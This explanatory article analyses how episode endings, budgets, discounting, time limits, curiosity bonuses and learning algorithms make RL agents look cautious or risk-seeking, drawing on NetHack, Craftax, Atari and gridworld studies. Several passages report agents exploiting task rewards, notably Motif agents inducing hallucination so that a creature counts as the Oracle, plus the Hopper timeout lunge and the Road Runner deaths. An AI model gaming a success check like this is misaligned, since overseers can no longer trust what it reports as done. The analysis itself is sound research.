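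Current models differ widely in how often they guess. AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model guesses on the questions it fails to answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

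The guessing rates don't show that OpenAI trained Astra without a penalty for wrong answers, or that Google trained Argon with a heavy one. A model's guessing rate depends on both the threshold it has learned and how well it judges its own chances. Suppose a model answers only when it puts its chance of being right above 50%, as it should under a penalty of 1. If it is overconfident and its true chance on those questions is 20%, it will still give many wrong answers. Another model might judge its chances accurately and answer at 20% because nothing in its training discouraged it. Both models could have the same guessing rate on the test.

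A tester could separate the two by collecting each model's confidence estimates, checking them against how often its answers are correct, and then announcing different penalties for wrong answers. A model that responds to the penalty, c, should answer fewer questions as c rises from 0 to 9.

Gemini 4 Argon guessed on only 4% of the quiz questions it failed to answer correctly, and it also ran the four Minecraft players. We might have called it cautious from the quiz alone, or reckless from the 605 deaths alone. A wrong answer in the quiz was final, while a failed attack in Minecraft usually meant a walk back from bed, and the players could try again as often as they liked.

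## Checking how endings, time limits and budgets change the choice

How much an agent loses by failing depends partly on rules that designers tend to treat as minor details, such as what ends an episode, how many steps it can last and whether the agent can try again. These rules can make an agent bold or cautious even if its designer asked only for the highest average return.

An ending gives the agent a reason for caution, because it loses any rewards it could still have earned, but also a reason for boldness, because it avoids any further losses. Which reason is stronger depends on how much the agent has to lose and how long it could have continued.

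### A budget that runs out

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, worked out this balance for an agent with a budget. In each round the agent picks an action, and the reward adds to the budget or reduces it. The episode ends when the budget reaches zero, as when a firm goes bankrupt or an animal starves. If b is the budget and r the reward, the new budget is

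b + max(−b, r)

An agent with $1 that loses $10 therefore ends up with nothing instead of owing $9, and the loss counts as only $1. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call this limited liability. (In company law, the term means that shareholders can lose only what they invested.)

The value of having a budget b with n rounds left is then

v(b, n) = E[max(−b, r)] + Σ P(b′) v(b′, n − 1)

E is the average over possible rewards, and P(b′) is the chance that the next budget is b′. The sum covers only positive budgets, because an agent with no budget left earns no further reward.

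The first term favours bold actions because the agent's liability is limited. An agent with $1 that bets $10 on a fair coin gains 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1, or $4.50, on average, because it can lose only the $1 it has. If it had to pay its losses in full, it would gain nothing on average. The second term favours survival, because any chance of ruin removes part of the future from the sum. Neither term includes a preference for or against risk.

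The running example in the paper is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's goodwill. A satisfied user adds 10 points, a dissatisfied user takes away 20 and a very dissatisfied user takes away 100. The assistant has three options:

- It can ask for more detail, which always earns 1 point.
- It can give a moderate answer, which satisfies the user 90% of the time and otherwise leaves the user dissatisfied.
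- It can give an extremely detailed answer, which satisfies the user 95% of the time and otherwise leaves the user very dissatisfied.

The moderate answer has the highest average score, 7 points against 4.5 for the detailed answer. But an assistant with 10 points of goodwill and one round left can't lose more than 10 points. This limit raises the average to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 points for the moderate answer and 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9 points for the detailed one, so the assistant should choose the detailed answer even though it risks the worst reaction.

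In a long conversation, low goodwill has the opposite effect. Jarne Ornia and colleagues found that between 100 and 200 rounds, the assistant stops giving the risky answer when goodwill is low. Instead, it asks for more detail, slowly building goodwill until it can survive a bad reaction.

They prove a general version of this pattern. An agent with a large enough budget simply picks the action with the highest average reward. A budget that covers the worst possible loss in every remaining round is always enough, because ruin is then impossible, so the agent needs less as the end approaches. An agent with a low budget and many rounds ahead becomes cautious. Its future rewards grow with the number of rounds, so even a small improvement in its chance of survival eventually outweighs a better immediate reward, provided that it can escape from a low budget within a few rounds. With a low budget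 and few rounds left, the agent becomes what the paper calls risk-seeking. (One sentence in the paper links large budgets to caution, but the proofs and the closing discussion support the pattern given here.)

Jarne Ornia and colleagues call an agent risk-seeking if it weights each possible gain by its probability, ignores the possible losses and picks the action with the highest total. They note that this isn't the usual sense of the term. By their definition, an agent that takes a certain $6 over a coin flip that wins or loses $10 is risk-seeking, because the flip's gains come to only $5. The categories overlap, so the same choice is also risk-neutral and survival-minded. The theorem therefore describes agents that disregard losses they will never bear, which is different from preferring risk.

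### The coin game

In one of the paper's examples, a player chooses each round between a silver coin, which always pays $1, and a golden coin, which wins or loses $10 with equal chance. The player starts with $1, and the game stops if the money runs out. For a three-round game, we can work out by hand which coin the player should choose first.

The method is backward induction, which solves the last round first and then works back. With one round left and b dollars in hand, the silver coin leaves the player with b + 1. If b is 10 or less, the golden coin leaves either b + 10 or nothing, which averages 0.5b + 5, so the golden coin is better below $8. A player with more than $10 can pay a loss in full, so the golden coin leaves b on average and the silver coin is better.

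With two rounds left, the player has $2 after a silver opening, or $11 after a golden opening that won. From $2, both coins are worth 6.5. The silver coin leads to $3 with one round to go, which is worth 6.5, and the golden coin leads either to $12, worth 13, or to nothing. From $11, the silver coin leads to $12, worth 13. The golden coin leads either to $21, worth 22, or to $1, worth 5.5. The golden coin's average of 13.75 is higher than the silver coin's 13, so the player should gamble again.

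A golden opening therefore yields half of $13.75, or $6.875, while a silver opening yields $6.50, with the starting dollar included in both totals. The second gamble is worth taking even for a player who already has $11, because a loss would leave the player with $1 and one round left, and another loss would then cost only that dollar.

The silver coin is the better opening in a ten-round game, by the same recursion. Opening with silver is worth $11, because the player's best strategy is then to collect a dollar every round. Opening with gold gives an even chance of $11 with nine rounds left. That position is worth $20, so the golden opening is worth $10 on average. The table shows how the comparison changes with the length of the game.

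| Rounds | Silver coin first | Golden coin first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | $5.50 |
| 2 | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| 3 | $6.50 | $6.88 |
| 5 | $7.63 | $7.72 |
| 8 | $9.00 | $9.00 |
| 9 | $10.00 | $9.50 |
| 10 | $11.00 | $10.00 |

Games of four, six and seven rounds are also ties, so opening with the golden coin is strictly better only in games of one, three or five rounds. In games of nine or more rounds, the player should open with the silver coin but may still gamble later. In a twelve-round game, the best plan is to collect a sure dollar in each of the first ten rounds and then, with $11 and two rounds left, switch to the golden coin. Someone who watched only the first ten rounds would think this player very careful.

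The agent's owner may have to pay the debts that the agent escapes. If the owner must cover every loss in full and the agent plays the three-round game in the way that suits it best, the owner ends with $1.25 on average, compared with $4 from three silver coins. A heavier penalty does little to correct this. In a one-round game, raising the loss from $10 to $1,000 makes no difference to an agent with $1. Over three rounds, it lowers the value of a golden opening because an agent with $11 could no longer survive a loss. But the value falls only to $6.50, the same as for a silver opening.

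In NetHack's staircase task, health works like a budget because the hero dies when it reaches zero, but unlike in this model, the reward doesn't depend on how much is left. Until the hero reaches the stairs, the limited-liability term is practically zero and only the survival term matters. The limited-liability term would matter if a designer took away a point of reward for every health point lost. A kick at a wall does 3 points of damage on average, but a hero with 1 health point left would lose at most 1 point of reward.

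### Five language models play the coin game

Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave the coin game to five language models, all since superseded, and asked each what it would pick in the first round. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The other two, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were not. The prompt described the player as rational and wanting the highest expected returns.

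In the three-round game, all three reasoning models chose the golden coin when invited to compute for as long as they needed, and silver when asked for a fast, intuitive answer. The other two models chose silver even when invited to compute. In the ten-round game, all five chose silver. The reasoning models' choices therefore match the recursion when they had time to work it out.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues don't present this as statistically significant evidence, and they leave a thorough study to future work. The printed answers are another reason for caution. For the three-round game, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct values for both openings, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a careful calculation without showing one. In the ten-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly but valued the golden opening at $4.50 in winnings instead of $9, because it charged the player the full $10 for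 a loss.

The prompt was also ambiguous. A losing player must pay $10 and the game stops when the money runs out, but the prompt didn't specify whether the player still owes the missing $9. If the debt counts, a silver opening leads to $4 and a golden one to $2 at most, so silver is right. Both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash described the losing player as having −$9, so they may have correctly solved the version in which the debt counts. If so, their choice is weak evidence of either caution or poor reasoning.

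The prompt included an instruction to maximise expected returns, so the test mainly measures whether the models could find the best move. A strongly risk-averse model could still have followed the instruction and picked the golden coin.

### What discounting does

A discount factor affects the choice between a quick danger and a slow, safe alternative. With a factor of 0.999, a delay of 20 steps multiplies the value of reaching the stairs by 0.999²⁰, or 0.98. Twenty searches therefore cost the agent about 2% of that value. If a dangerous action would save the 20 steps and lead to an equally good position, the agent should accept up to a 2% risk of death. In general, the risk worth taking to save n steps is

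1 − γⁿ

as long as death carries no penalty. To avoid the 176-turn search of a closed room, the agent should accept a risk of up to 16%. With a factor of 0.99, the limits rise to 18% for 20 steps and 83% for 176. An agent trained with the lower factor could look reckless next to one trained with the higher, though both have the same reward and neither cares about risk as such. Küttler and colleagues state the factor of 0.999 only for the runs with a curiosity bonus, so the limits for their basic agents may have been different.

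Discounting can also make an agent appear to like uncertainty. If one route to the stairs always takes 200 steps and another takes either 100 or 300 with equal chance, both average 200 steps. But the certain route is worth 0.999²⁰⁰, or 0.819 of the reward, while the uncertain one is worth the average of 0.905 and 0.741, or 0.823. The agent should prefer the uncertain route, because arriving 100 steps early gains slightly more than arriving 100 steps late loses.

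This preference is weak at a discount factor of 0.999, where the uncertain route is worth as much as one that always takes 195 steps. At 0.99, it is worth as much as one that always takes about 156 steps. A researcher who tests for risk preference with gambles on arrival time could therefore mistake ordinary discounting for risk-seeking. The simplest remedy is to make every option in the test take the same number of steps.

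If a designer adds a penalty for death, discounting shrinks that too. With a discount factor of 0.999, a penalty 693 steps ahead counts half as much as an immediate one. The agent would then give less weight to slow dangers, such as running out of food, than to a fight in the next room.

### Time limits

An agent near the end of an episode has less to lose because fewer steps remain. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* with a two-state problem. The agent starts in the first state and can stay there for no reward or jump to the second for a reward of 1. Once in the second state, it is trapped and loses 1 point in every later step. The best plan is to wait and jump in the very last step, because the episode ends before the agent receives any penalty.

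In their *Queue of Cars* problem, a car stands nine slots from an exit, behind slow traffic. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving it forward one slot. Overtaking has an 80% chance of moving it forward, but also a 10% chance of a collision that ends the episode. The only reward is 1 point for reaching the exit.

With unlimited time and no discounting, the car should always wait its turn. If it is one slot from the exit with one step left, it should overtake, because overtaking succeeds 80% of the time and waiting only 50%. With two steps left, it should wait first and overtake only if the queue doesn't move. This succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 88% for overtaking at once and trying again if the first attempt leaves the car where it was. One extra step therefore changes the best choice, even though the car, the road and the reward are the same. A car nine slots away with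 nine steps left has a 13% chance of reaching the exit if it overtakes every time and a 0.2% chance if it always waits.

Pardo and colleagues trained agents on this problem with a standard learning algorithm. Agents that received the remaining time as an input learned to adjust their overtaking to it. The others couldn't, and each settled on a fixed mixture of waiting and overtaking that depended on the random starting point of its training. So a time limit can make an agent take more risks near the end only if the agent can tell how much time is left.

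In the staircase task, an episode could last up to 1,000 steps. A hero at a locked door might have a 200-step detour that succeeds 70% of the time, while going through the door succeeds 80% of the time if the hero survives forcing it. With 400 steps left, the break-even risk of death from forcing the door is 12.5%. With 150 steps left, there is no time for the detour, so any risk short of certain death is worth taking. We would therefore expect more dangerous kicks late in an episode, if the agent can keep track of time. It might have been able to, since NetHack displays a turn counter and the network had a memory, but Küttler and colleagues don't report whether behaviour changed near the limit. A researcher could test this by saving a game in front of a door and restarting the agent there with the episode clock, including anything the agent can observe of it, set to different times.

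A limit on lack of progress could affect searching much more than a limit on total length. At 22 searches for each of the eight spots in the closed room, the full search would leave more than 800 of the 1,000 steps allowed in the 2020 task. Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, gave language-model agents 5,000 steps per episode of NetHack, but ended an episode after 150 steps without progress. Some of the agents could call ready-made routines, including one for searching a room for hidden doors and one for kicking doors open. In 150 steps, an agent could search only six of the eight spots. If unsuccessful searching counts as a lack of progress, a patient agent could lose the episode before finishing the search, and it should try something faster. The paper doesn't define progress. If it means that the game's clock advances, searching wouldn't trigger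 the limit, because each search takes a turn.

An agent's behavior also depends on how the learning algorithm treats a timeout. Designers often cut episodes short only to give the agent more varied experience, and want it to behave as if the task continued. In an experiment by Pardo and colleagues, the algorithm instead treated the timeout as a real ending, and the agent received the remaining time as an input. The agent controlled Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and earned reward for moving forward. It learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which gained some distance, and the episode ended before the fall could reduce its reward.

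Another version of the algorithm added the estimated value of the robot's situation when the episode was cut off, so staying upright still counted. After training in episodes of only 200 steps, this robot could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

### Agents that end the episode early

The opposite error occurs when the rewards during an episode are so low that the agent prefers to end it. The standard example is a small grid from the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. It has four columns and three rows, with a blocked square in the middle of the second column. The top right square is worth +1 and the square below it −1. *Grid-world ad Russell*, a course page on the problem, explains that reaching either square ends the episode. The agent starts in the bottom left corner. *Optimal Policies Value Iteration* (Wollowski, 2020) describes how a move goes in the intended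 direction 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. An agent that bumps into a wall stays where it is.

The designer also sets a reward for each step, usually −0.04. Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, sorts the best policies by how unpleasant this makes life in the grid. Solving the grid without discounting gives the following limits. (Some editions of the textbook print slightly different ones.)

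| Cost of each step | What the best policy does |
|---|---|
| Less than 0 (each step earns reward) | Avoids both exits and stays in the grid forever |
| 0 to 0.022 | Never risks the −1 square, even if that means pushing against a wall until a slip moves the agent away |
| 0.022 to 0.045 | Accepts a slip into the −1 square only when the agent is already next to it |
| 0.045 to 0.453 | Takes the shortcut past the −1 square from the third square of the bottom row |
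| 0.453 to 1.650 | Steps into the −1 square on purpose from the bottom right corner |
| More than 1.650 | Takes the nearest exit from anywhere, even if it is the −1 |

The limit of 0.453 comes from the choice in the bottom right corner, where the agent can go up into the −1 square or left towards the +1. Going up gives it an 80% chance of entering the −1 square and a 10% chance of slipping left, and going left reverses these chances. Either way, it stays put 10% of the time. Going up is therefore better exactly when the square on the left is worth less than −1. This happens once the penalty per step exceeds 0.453, because of the penalties the agent would collect on the walk from there to the +1.

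Changing only the penalty per step can thus make the same agent, which has no attitude to risk, refuse all danger, accept some or deliberately choose the worst exit. Designers often add a small penalty per step to make an agent hurry, but in the grid a larger one can make it hurry to the worst exit. This can't explain deaths in the staircase task, where the deductions for wasted actions were too small to make dying early worthwhile.

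An agent may also seek death because of what happens next. In the Atari game Road Runner, the player controls a bird that collects seed while running from a coyote. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a trick that agents were already known to learn in this game. The agent lets itself be killed at a precise moment on the first level. It loses a life, but the game continues and it repeats part of that level, where it earns more points than it would on the second.

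Unlike the agent in the grid, this one isn't following the best possible policy. The second level takes a long time to master, and Saunders and colleagues call the trick a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the agent's behaviour lower its score, though a very different way of playing would raise it. They add that a human player would never get stuck there. The agent dies on purpose because it is still bad at the second level, and dying keeps it from getting the practice it needs to improve. Starting some training episodes on the second level would show whether the deaths stop once the agent can earn more by staying alive.

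## Finding out how the agent discovered the action

The Road Runner agent got stuck because it never had enough practice at the second level. The kicking agents could have failed to learn to kick for a similar reason. An agent may never learn an action that is well worth taking, because its early attempts bring only the drawbacks. An explanation of the kicking therefore has to cover how the agents got through that early stage.

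### Why the first kicks go badly

The agent receives a reward only for reaching the stairs. To benefit from kicking a door, it has to choose the kick action beside the door, choose the right direction, repeat both after every failure and then find the stairs. The game displays the prompt for a direction as a text message. The network that Küttler and colleagues used did not receive these messages, so it had to rely on its memory to register that the last key pressed was a kick.

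Suppose the hero stands directly in front of a locked door, away from any corner, so that the eight squares around it are one door, two wall and five floor. The agent keeps kicking in random directions. Each kick at the door has a 40% chance of opening it, and each kick at a wall does 1 to 5 points of damage. A hero with 12 health points then has a 45% chance of dying before the door opens, even without monsters. The chance was 0.3% for the moderately skilled agent in the earlier example, which hit the wall with one kick in ten.

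A beginner also gains less from an open door, because it hasn't yet learned to find the stairs on the other side. Say it has a 4% chance of reaching them by wandering out of another exit, and a 5% chance once it is through the door. The break-even risk is then 0.01/0.05, or 20%, and the actual risk is 45%. The algorithm should therefore make kicking less likely for this beginner, although the same kick is a good choice for an agent whose chances are 30% and 80%. A few unlucky deaths can also lead a learner to abandon an action too early.

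### What helped the agents of 2020

The short list of actions made it easier for the agent to discover kicking by chance. If the list held the game's 16 movement actions plus searching, kicking and eating, it had 19 entries. An agent pressing keys at random would then have a 1 in 361 (19²) chance of kicking in a particular direction, compared with 1 in 8,649 (93²) if it had all 93 actions. If a random agent spent one step in every thousand in front of a locked door, over a billion steps it would kick open about 1,100 doors with the short list and about 46 with the full one. The short list therefore made the discovery much faster, but it may not have been essential, since a random agent would still open some doors with the full list.

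The training also included a small bonus for varied actions. Researchers measure variety by entropy, which is highest when the policy gives every action the same chance. In these runs the bonus worked roughly like an extra reward of

0.0001 × ln(1/p)

for choosing an action that the policy picks with probability p. An action that the policy picks once in 1,000 times earns about 0.0007 this way. Reaching the stairs counts as 0.76 after clipping, so the bonus can make up for a loss of only about 0.1 percentage points in the chance of success. If kicking looks clearly worse than walking down an open corridor, the bonus won't save it. But in a sealed room from which the agent has never escaped, every action looks equally worthless, and even a tiny bonus keeps the agent trying all of them. Sealed rooms are where the agent most needs to kick.

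Küttler and colleagues did not vary this bonus, so its contribution is unknown. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) compares several methods over a billion steps in Craftax, a game modelled partly on NetHack. A new method with no bonus for variety or novelty did about as well as versions of PPO (a standard learning algorithm) that had such bonuses, and better than PPO without them. An entropy bonus is therefore only one of the ways to keep an agent exploring.

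Küttler and colleagues suggest that the random levels helped the agent discover kicking. Some levels are easy, for instance because the stairs are close by, and on these an agent can learn that stairs are valuable and how to walk to them. The network's value estimates then rise as soon as stairs come into view, so a kick that opens a door onto a staircase gets credit within a step or two. Without the easy levels, the algorithm would have to trace the 100 points back through the whole journey. This explanation is plausible, but the 2020 experiments did not test it.

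The agents could also die or get injured an enormous number of times without losing points. If the designers had taken away a point for every health point lost, the beginner would have lost an average of 3 points for each stray kick at a wall, immediately and with certainty, while the 100 points for the stairs would still have been distant and unlikely.

The designers had therefore made the discovery much easier. They put kicking on the short list of actions and left out the safer tools for opening a lock. The game's own level generator supplied the easy levels. But nobody rewarded the agents for kicking or showed them a successful kick. The agents had to learn for themselves that doors are the right target and that a failed kick is worth repeating.

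### Isolating the kick

To find out which of these aids mattered, a researcher needs levels in which kicking is the only obstacle. In *MiniHack the Planet*, Samvelyan, Kirk and colleagues (2021) built a tool for making such levels from NetHack's own parts. In their LockedDoor task, the agent must learn to kick a locked door in the right direction, whereas it can complete the staircase task without kicking. One version of LockedDoor fixes the positions of the hero and the door, and another randomises them.

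The agent chooses from 75 actions in this task, so a random agent has only a 1 in 5,625 chance of kicking in a particular direction. Samvelyan and colleagues report that their standard agents, trained with the same method as the 2020 agents, could solve the simple tasks that involve one object and one action, including the locked door. This suggests that an agent can discover kicking even when it has many actions to choose from, at least if a door is always close by. Unlike the 2020 agents, however, these agents had the advantage of receiving the game's messages, including the question "In what direction?"

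The agents did worse when a locked door was part of a longer journey. In a level with two rooms, locking the door made learning harder. With four rooms, the agents made progress on the plain version and on one with monsters, but none on the locked version. Every level in each of these tasks has the same number of rooms, so the agents had no easier levels to practise on.

Another of their experiments let an agent practise on easier levels. One program, the adversary, designed small rooms by placing walls, lava, monsters and locked doors, and two agents tried to solve them. The adversary earned reward when the second agent did much better than the first, so it gained nothing from impossible rooms, where both failed, or trivial ones, where both succeeded. The first agent trained only in these small rooms, yet it improved on a two-room level with locked doors, monsters and lava. Agents trained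 directly on that level had learned nothing. This supports the idea that easier levels teach skills for harder ones, though the experiment didn't separate kicking from the other skills.

The LockedDoor task would allow more controlled tests, because a researcher could change only the number of actions, or only the share of levels with an open door, and count how many steps the agent needs before it kicks reliably. The tool also lets the researcher attach rewards and penalties to events, so they could use the same level to measure how much a penalty for injury delays the discovery.

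### A reward for unfamiliar situations

The curiosity bonus in the 2020 experiments was Random Network Distillation, or RND, which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced. It is an intrinsic reward, an extra reward that the learning system gives itself. Two neural networks receive the same observation x. The target network f has random weights that never change, and it turns the observation into a list of numbers. The predictor network g learns to reproduce that list. The bonus is the squared error

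‖g(x) − f(x)‖²

The target's numbers have no meaning, but the predictor gets better at reproducing them for observations it has seen often, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar situation. To check this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor mostly on images of the handwritten digit 0, with a few images of another digit. The error on new images of the other digit fell as they included more examples of it.

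An older kind of curiosity bonus rewards errors in predicting what will happen next, so it draws the agent to random events. An agent with such a bonus could spend its time watching static on a television, because it can never predict the next picture. Burda and colleagues trained one on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, and it ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The experimenters had made the game repeat some actions at random, so the agent could not reliably predict whether its next step would take it across the boundary. Someone who saw only this behaviour might have concluded that the agent liked gambling. RND avoids the problem because its target always gives the same output for the same observation.

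In the staircase task, RND helped three characters and hurt the fourth.

| Character | Success without RND | Success with RND | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monk | 77.26% | 90.84% | +13.58 |
| Tourist | 50.42% | 56.94% | +6.52 |
| Valkyrie | 74.62% | 90.96% | +16.34 |
| Wizard | 80.42% | 67.46% | −12.96 |

Küttler and colleagues don't explain why the wizard did worse or report whether RND made the agents kick sooner or more often. There is some reason to doubt that RND rewarded early kicks. As Samvelyan and colleagues point out, methods of this kind reward new situations, not new combinations of situation and action. A failed kick leaves the screen almost unchanged, so it earns very little. The bonus rises when the door opens and the hero sees something new. RND can therefore give the agent some reward at the open door, before it reaches the stairs, but the agent still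 has to get the door open first.

When Küttler and colleagues removed the game's reward and left only the RND bonus, the agents made no significant progress through the dungeon. One possible reason is that almost everything in NetHack is new, so novelty is a poor guide to what matters, but that doesn't explain well why the agents also failed when they played the same dungeon every time. The bonus may also have faded too soon. Küttler and colleagues found that it often collapsed quickly, and they slowed the predictor's learning to counter this.

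Intrinsic reward alone has worked better in other games. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained with only the RND bonus consistently found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) uses a different intrinsic reward, based on how much influence an agent has over its surroundings, in a simpler version of Craftax. In one run without any reward from the game, the agent learned to collect wood, build a crafting table and make a wooden sword.

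### Curiosity that continues after death

Burda and colleagues decided that a "game over" should not end the intrinsic return. They imagine a player attempting a difficult jump towards a possible secret room. If she fails, she only has to replay familiar parts of the game, which is dull. An agent whose return stops at game over would treat failure as losing everything it could still discover, and might become too cautious to try the jump.

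The break-even formula from the Minecraft example shows the size of the effect. Suppose Alice expects 10 units of novelty if she doesn't jump, 30 if she succeeds and 8 if she has to start again. If game over ends the return, jumping is worthwhile as long as the chance of failure is below 20/30, or 67%. If the return continues, the limit rises to 20/22, or 91%. In experiments with only the intrinsic reward, agents whose return continued after game over explored more rooms than agents whose return ended there.

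Burda and colleagues ended the return from the game's own reward at game over, as usual. Otherwise an agent could collect a reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this endlessly.

Küttler and colleagues copied both choices. In NetHack, this would give an agent that has seen everything in a sealed room a small incentive to die, because the next hero starts in a completely new dungeon and the curiosity bonus rewards novelty. They don't report whether this happened. Deliberate deaths probably don't explain the wizard's decline, because they would tend to shorten episodes, and the wizard's episodes became longer with RND, from an average of 253 turns to 317.

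RND can also attract agents to danger while they stay alive. Once the agents in Montezuma's Revenge had collected all the rewards they could reliably get, they often kept playing with deadly objects. They jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such situations are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience, which would keep the bonus high. In one recorded game, many peaks in the bonus came when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy.

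The bonus depends on unfamiliarity and contains no term for danger, although this behaviour looks like thrill-seeking. A researcher could test whether the agent is seeking novelty or danger by adding a harmless object that is just as hard to reach as the skull. An agent that seeks novelty should spend as much time with that object as with the skull. Starting many training episodes beside the skull should also reduce the attraction, because the skull would become familiar.

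### When exploring only loses points

In Pitfall!, an Atari game in which an explorer crosses a jungle, rewards are extremely rare and some mistakes take points away. Human players average 6,464 points. In experiments by Burda and colleagues, PPO averaged 0 and the agent with RND averaged −3. Neither found any positive reward. They describe this result as typical for the game and attribute it to how rare the rewards are.

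The penalties may make treasure even harder to find by discouraging exploration. An agent that has never found treasure has only ever lost points, so it learns to avoid whatever causes losses, and it can score exactly 0 by standing still. PPO averaged 0 and the more curious agent slightly less, which fits this explanation, but scores so close together are weak evidence. Agents could also finish near 0 because the treasure is too far away. Training one group without the penalties would show whether they discourage exploration. If they do, that group should visit more of the jungle, even if it still finds no treasure.

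### Better exploration finds stranger actions

Agents that explore better can also discover actions their designers never considered. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) used a language model to give NetHack agents some of the knowledge that the agents of 2020 lacked. They prompted the model, Llama 2, for its preference between pairs of messages from the game. They trained an intrinsic reward on these preferences, then trained agents on that reward, either alone or together with the game's own.

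"The door opens." was among the messages that earned the most reward. When the researchers asked the model to prefer agents that go down the dungeon, "In what direction?" also ranked near the top. NetHack displays this prompt after the player presses the kick key, among others. An agent with this reward can therefore earn some of it by pressing the kick key, before any door has opened.

One task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives at least five levels down. The 2020 agents had failed at it, apart from one valkyrie that succeeded by luck. Agents trained with the Motif reward and the task reward combined succeeded about 30% of the time, yet they almost never left the first level. They had learned to wait, sometimes for thousands of turns, until they met a yellow mold, a fungus-like monster, then kill it and eat the corpse, which made the hero hallucinate. A hallucinating hero sees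 monsters in the wrong shapes, and the software counted the task as complete if a nearby creature looked like the Oracle.

The last step was dangerous because the agent, which would normally attack a monster, had to stay beside one without fighting back and survive until it happened to take the right shape. The reward made this worthwhile. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the trick. Klissarov and colleagues argue that the Motif reward gave the agent new abilities, which it could use to exploit the task reward. In the game's score task, agents trained on the Motif reward alone killed more monsters and lived longer than agents trained on the score. An agent that dies early would rarely meet a yellow mold, so it would have little chance to learn what eating one can do.

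Small changes removed the behaviour. When the researchers reworded the instructions to the language model without changing their meaning much, the agents learned to go down and look for the real Oracle. In a version of the task that didn't count success during hallucination, agents still did well, though less often. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the case among 26 surprising solutions found by AI systems. The case is a reason not to infer an attitude to risk from a single strange action, since agents with nearly the same training reward may never discover that action.

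### What now makes discovery possible

Trial and error has become much faster since 2020, when a billion steps of NetHack took a laptop about 19 hours. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) report that an agent can train for a billion steps on the simpler version of their game Craftax in under an hour with one graphics processor. *PufferLib 2.0* (2025) reports that agents can train at 300,000 to 1.2 million steps a second on a consumer graphics card, in a set of fast, purpose-built games. At those speeds, a billion steps take between 14 and 56 minutes.

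*Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, 2026) describes what an agent can now discover without any prior knowledge of a game. The agent used PPO and a network with memory, and after 20 billion steps it earned 71% of the maximum return in the full version of Craftax. It had learned to make armour, cast fireballs and fight its way down to the sixth level of the dungeon.

To measure how hard the discoveries were, Cornelisse ran an untrained network for 1,000 episodes of up to 10,000 steps. The game has 67 achievements and rewards the agent the first time it reaches each one in an episode. Playing at random, the network reached only 14 of them. It placed a stone in about 1% of episodes and entered the dungeon in about 0.4%. Cornelisse concludes that the other 53 require learning, because the agent has to become good at the easy achievements before it can reach the harder ones.

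Her test does not rule out that random play would eventually reach some of the 53 achievements. An achievement with a 1 in 100,000 chance per episode would almost certainly not appear in 1,000 episodes, but it would appear about 20 times in two million, which is how many episodes 20 billion steps would allow at 10,000 steps each. Still, many achievements depend on a long series of earlier ones, and random play would not reach those even in two million episodes.

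The agent had no prior knowledge, but the designers of Craftax guided it with rewards all the way from the first simple tasks to the final boss. The staircase task, by contrast, has a single reward at the end. A version of Craftax that rewarded only beating the boss would be a much harder test of discovery. Agents that start with written knowledge, such as the language models that won Minecraft and NetHack, need far fewer attempts.

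More practice does not necessarily make an agent avoid deadly places. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) examines a PPO agent after 10 billion steps in the simpler version of Craftax. In each episode, the agent reached almost every achievement apart from the two hardest, eating a plant it had grown and collecting a diamond. Yet 69% of its episodes ended in lava. The share was 78% when it had collected a diamond and 64.2% when it had not.

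If the route to the diamond passed lava, the diamond may have been worth the danger. The agent may also have had little reason to avoid lava afterwards, because it had already collected nearly all the rewards available in the episode. Or it may have been bad at moving around lava, in which case more practice there would help. The percentages fit all three explanations. Recording when each death happened, and how much reward the agent could still have earned, would help distinguish them. If most of the deaths came after the last reward within reach, the agent probably never had much incentive to learn to avoid lava.

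## Separating the algorithm's bias from the reward's incentive

The learning algorithm can affect how much danger an agent accepts, as can the rewards and the agent's skill. Two agents trained with different algorithms on the same reward in the same environment may settle on different levels of risk, and someone who knew only the reward could mistake this for a difference in attitude.

### A walk along a cliff

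Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give the standard example in the *Q-learning* section of their reinforcement learning textbook. An agent crosses a grid of four rows and twelve columns, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten squares between these corners are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each step, or 100 points for a step off the cliff, which also returns it to the start. The shortest path runs along the cliff's edge and takes 13 steps, while a path along the top row takes 17.

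The agent takes the action with the highest estimated value 90% of the time and otherwise moves in a random direction. Researchers call this epsilon-greedy choice, where epsilon (ε) is the share of random choices, here 0.1.

Sutton and Barto compare two algorithms. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in situation s, and correct it after every step. SARSA uses the rule

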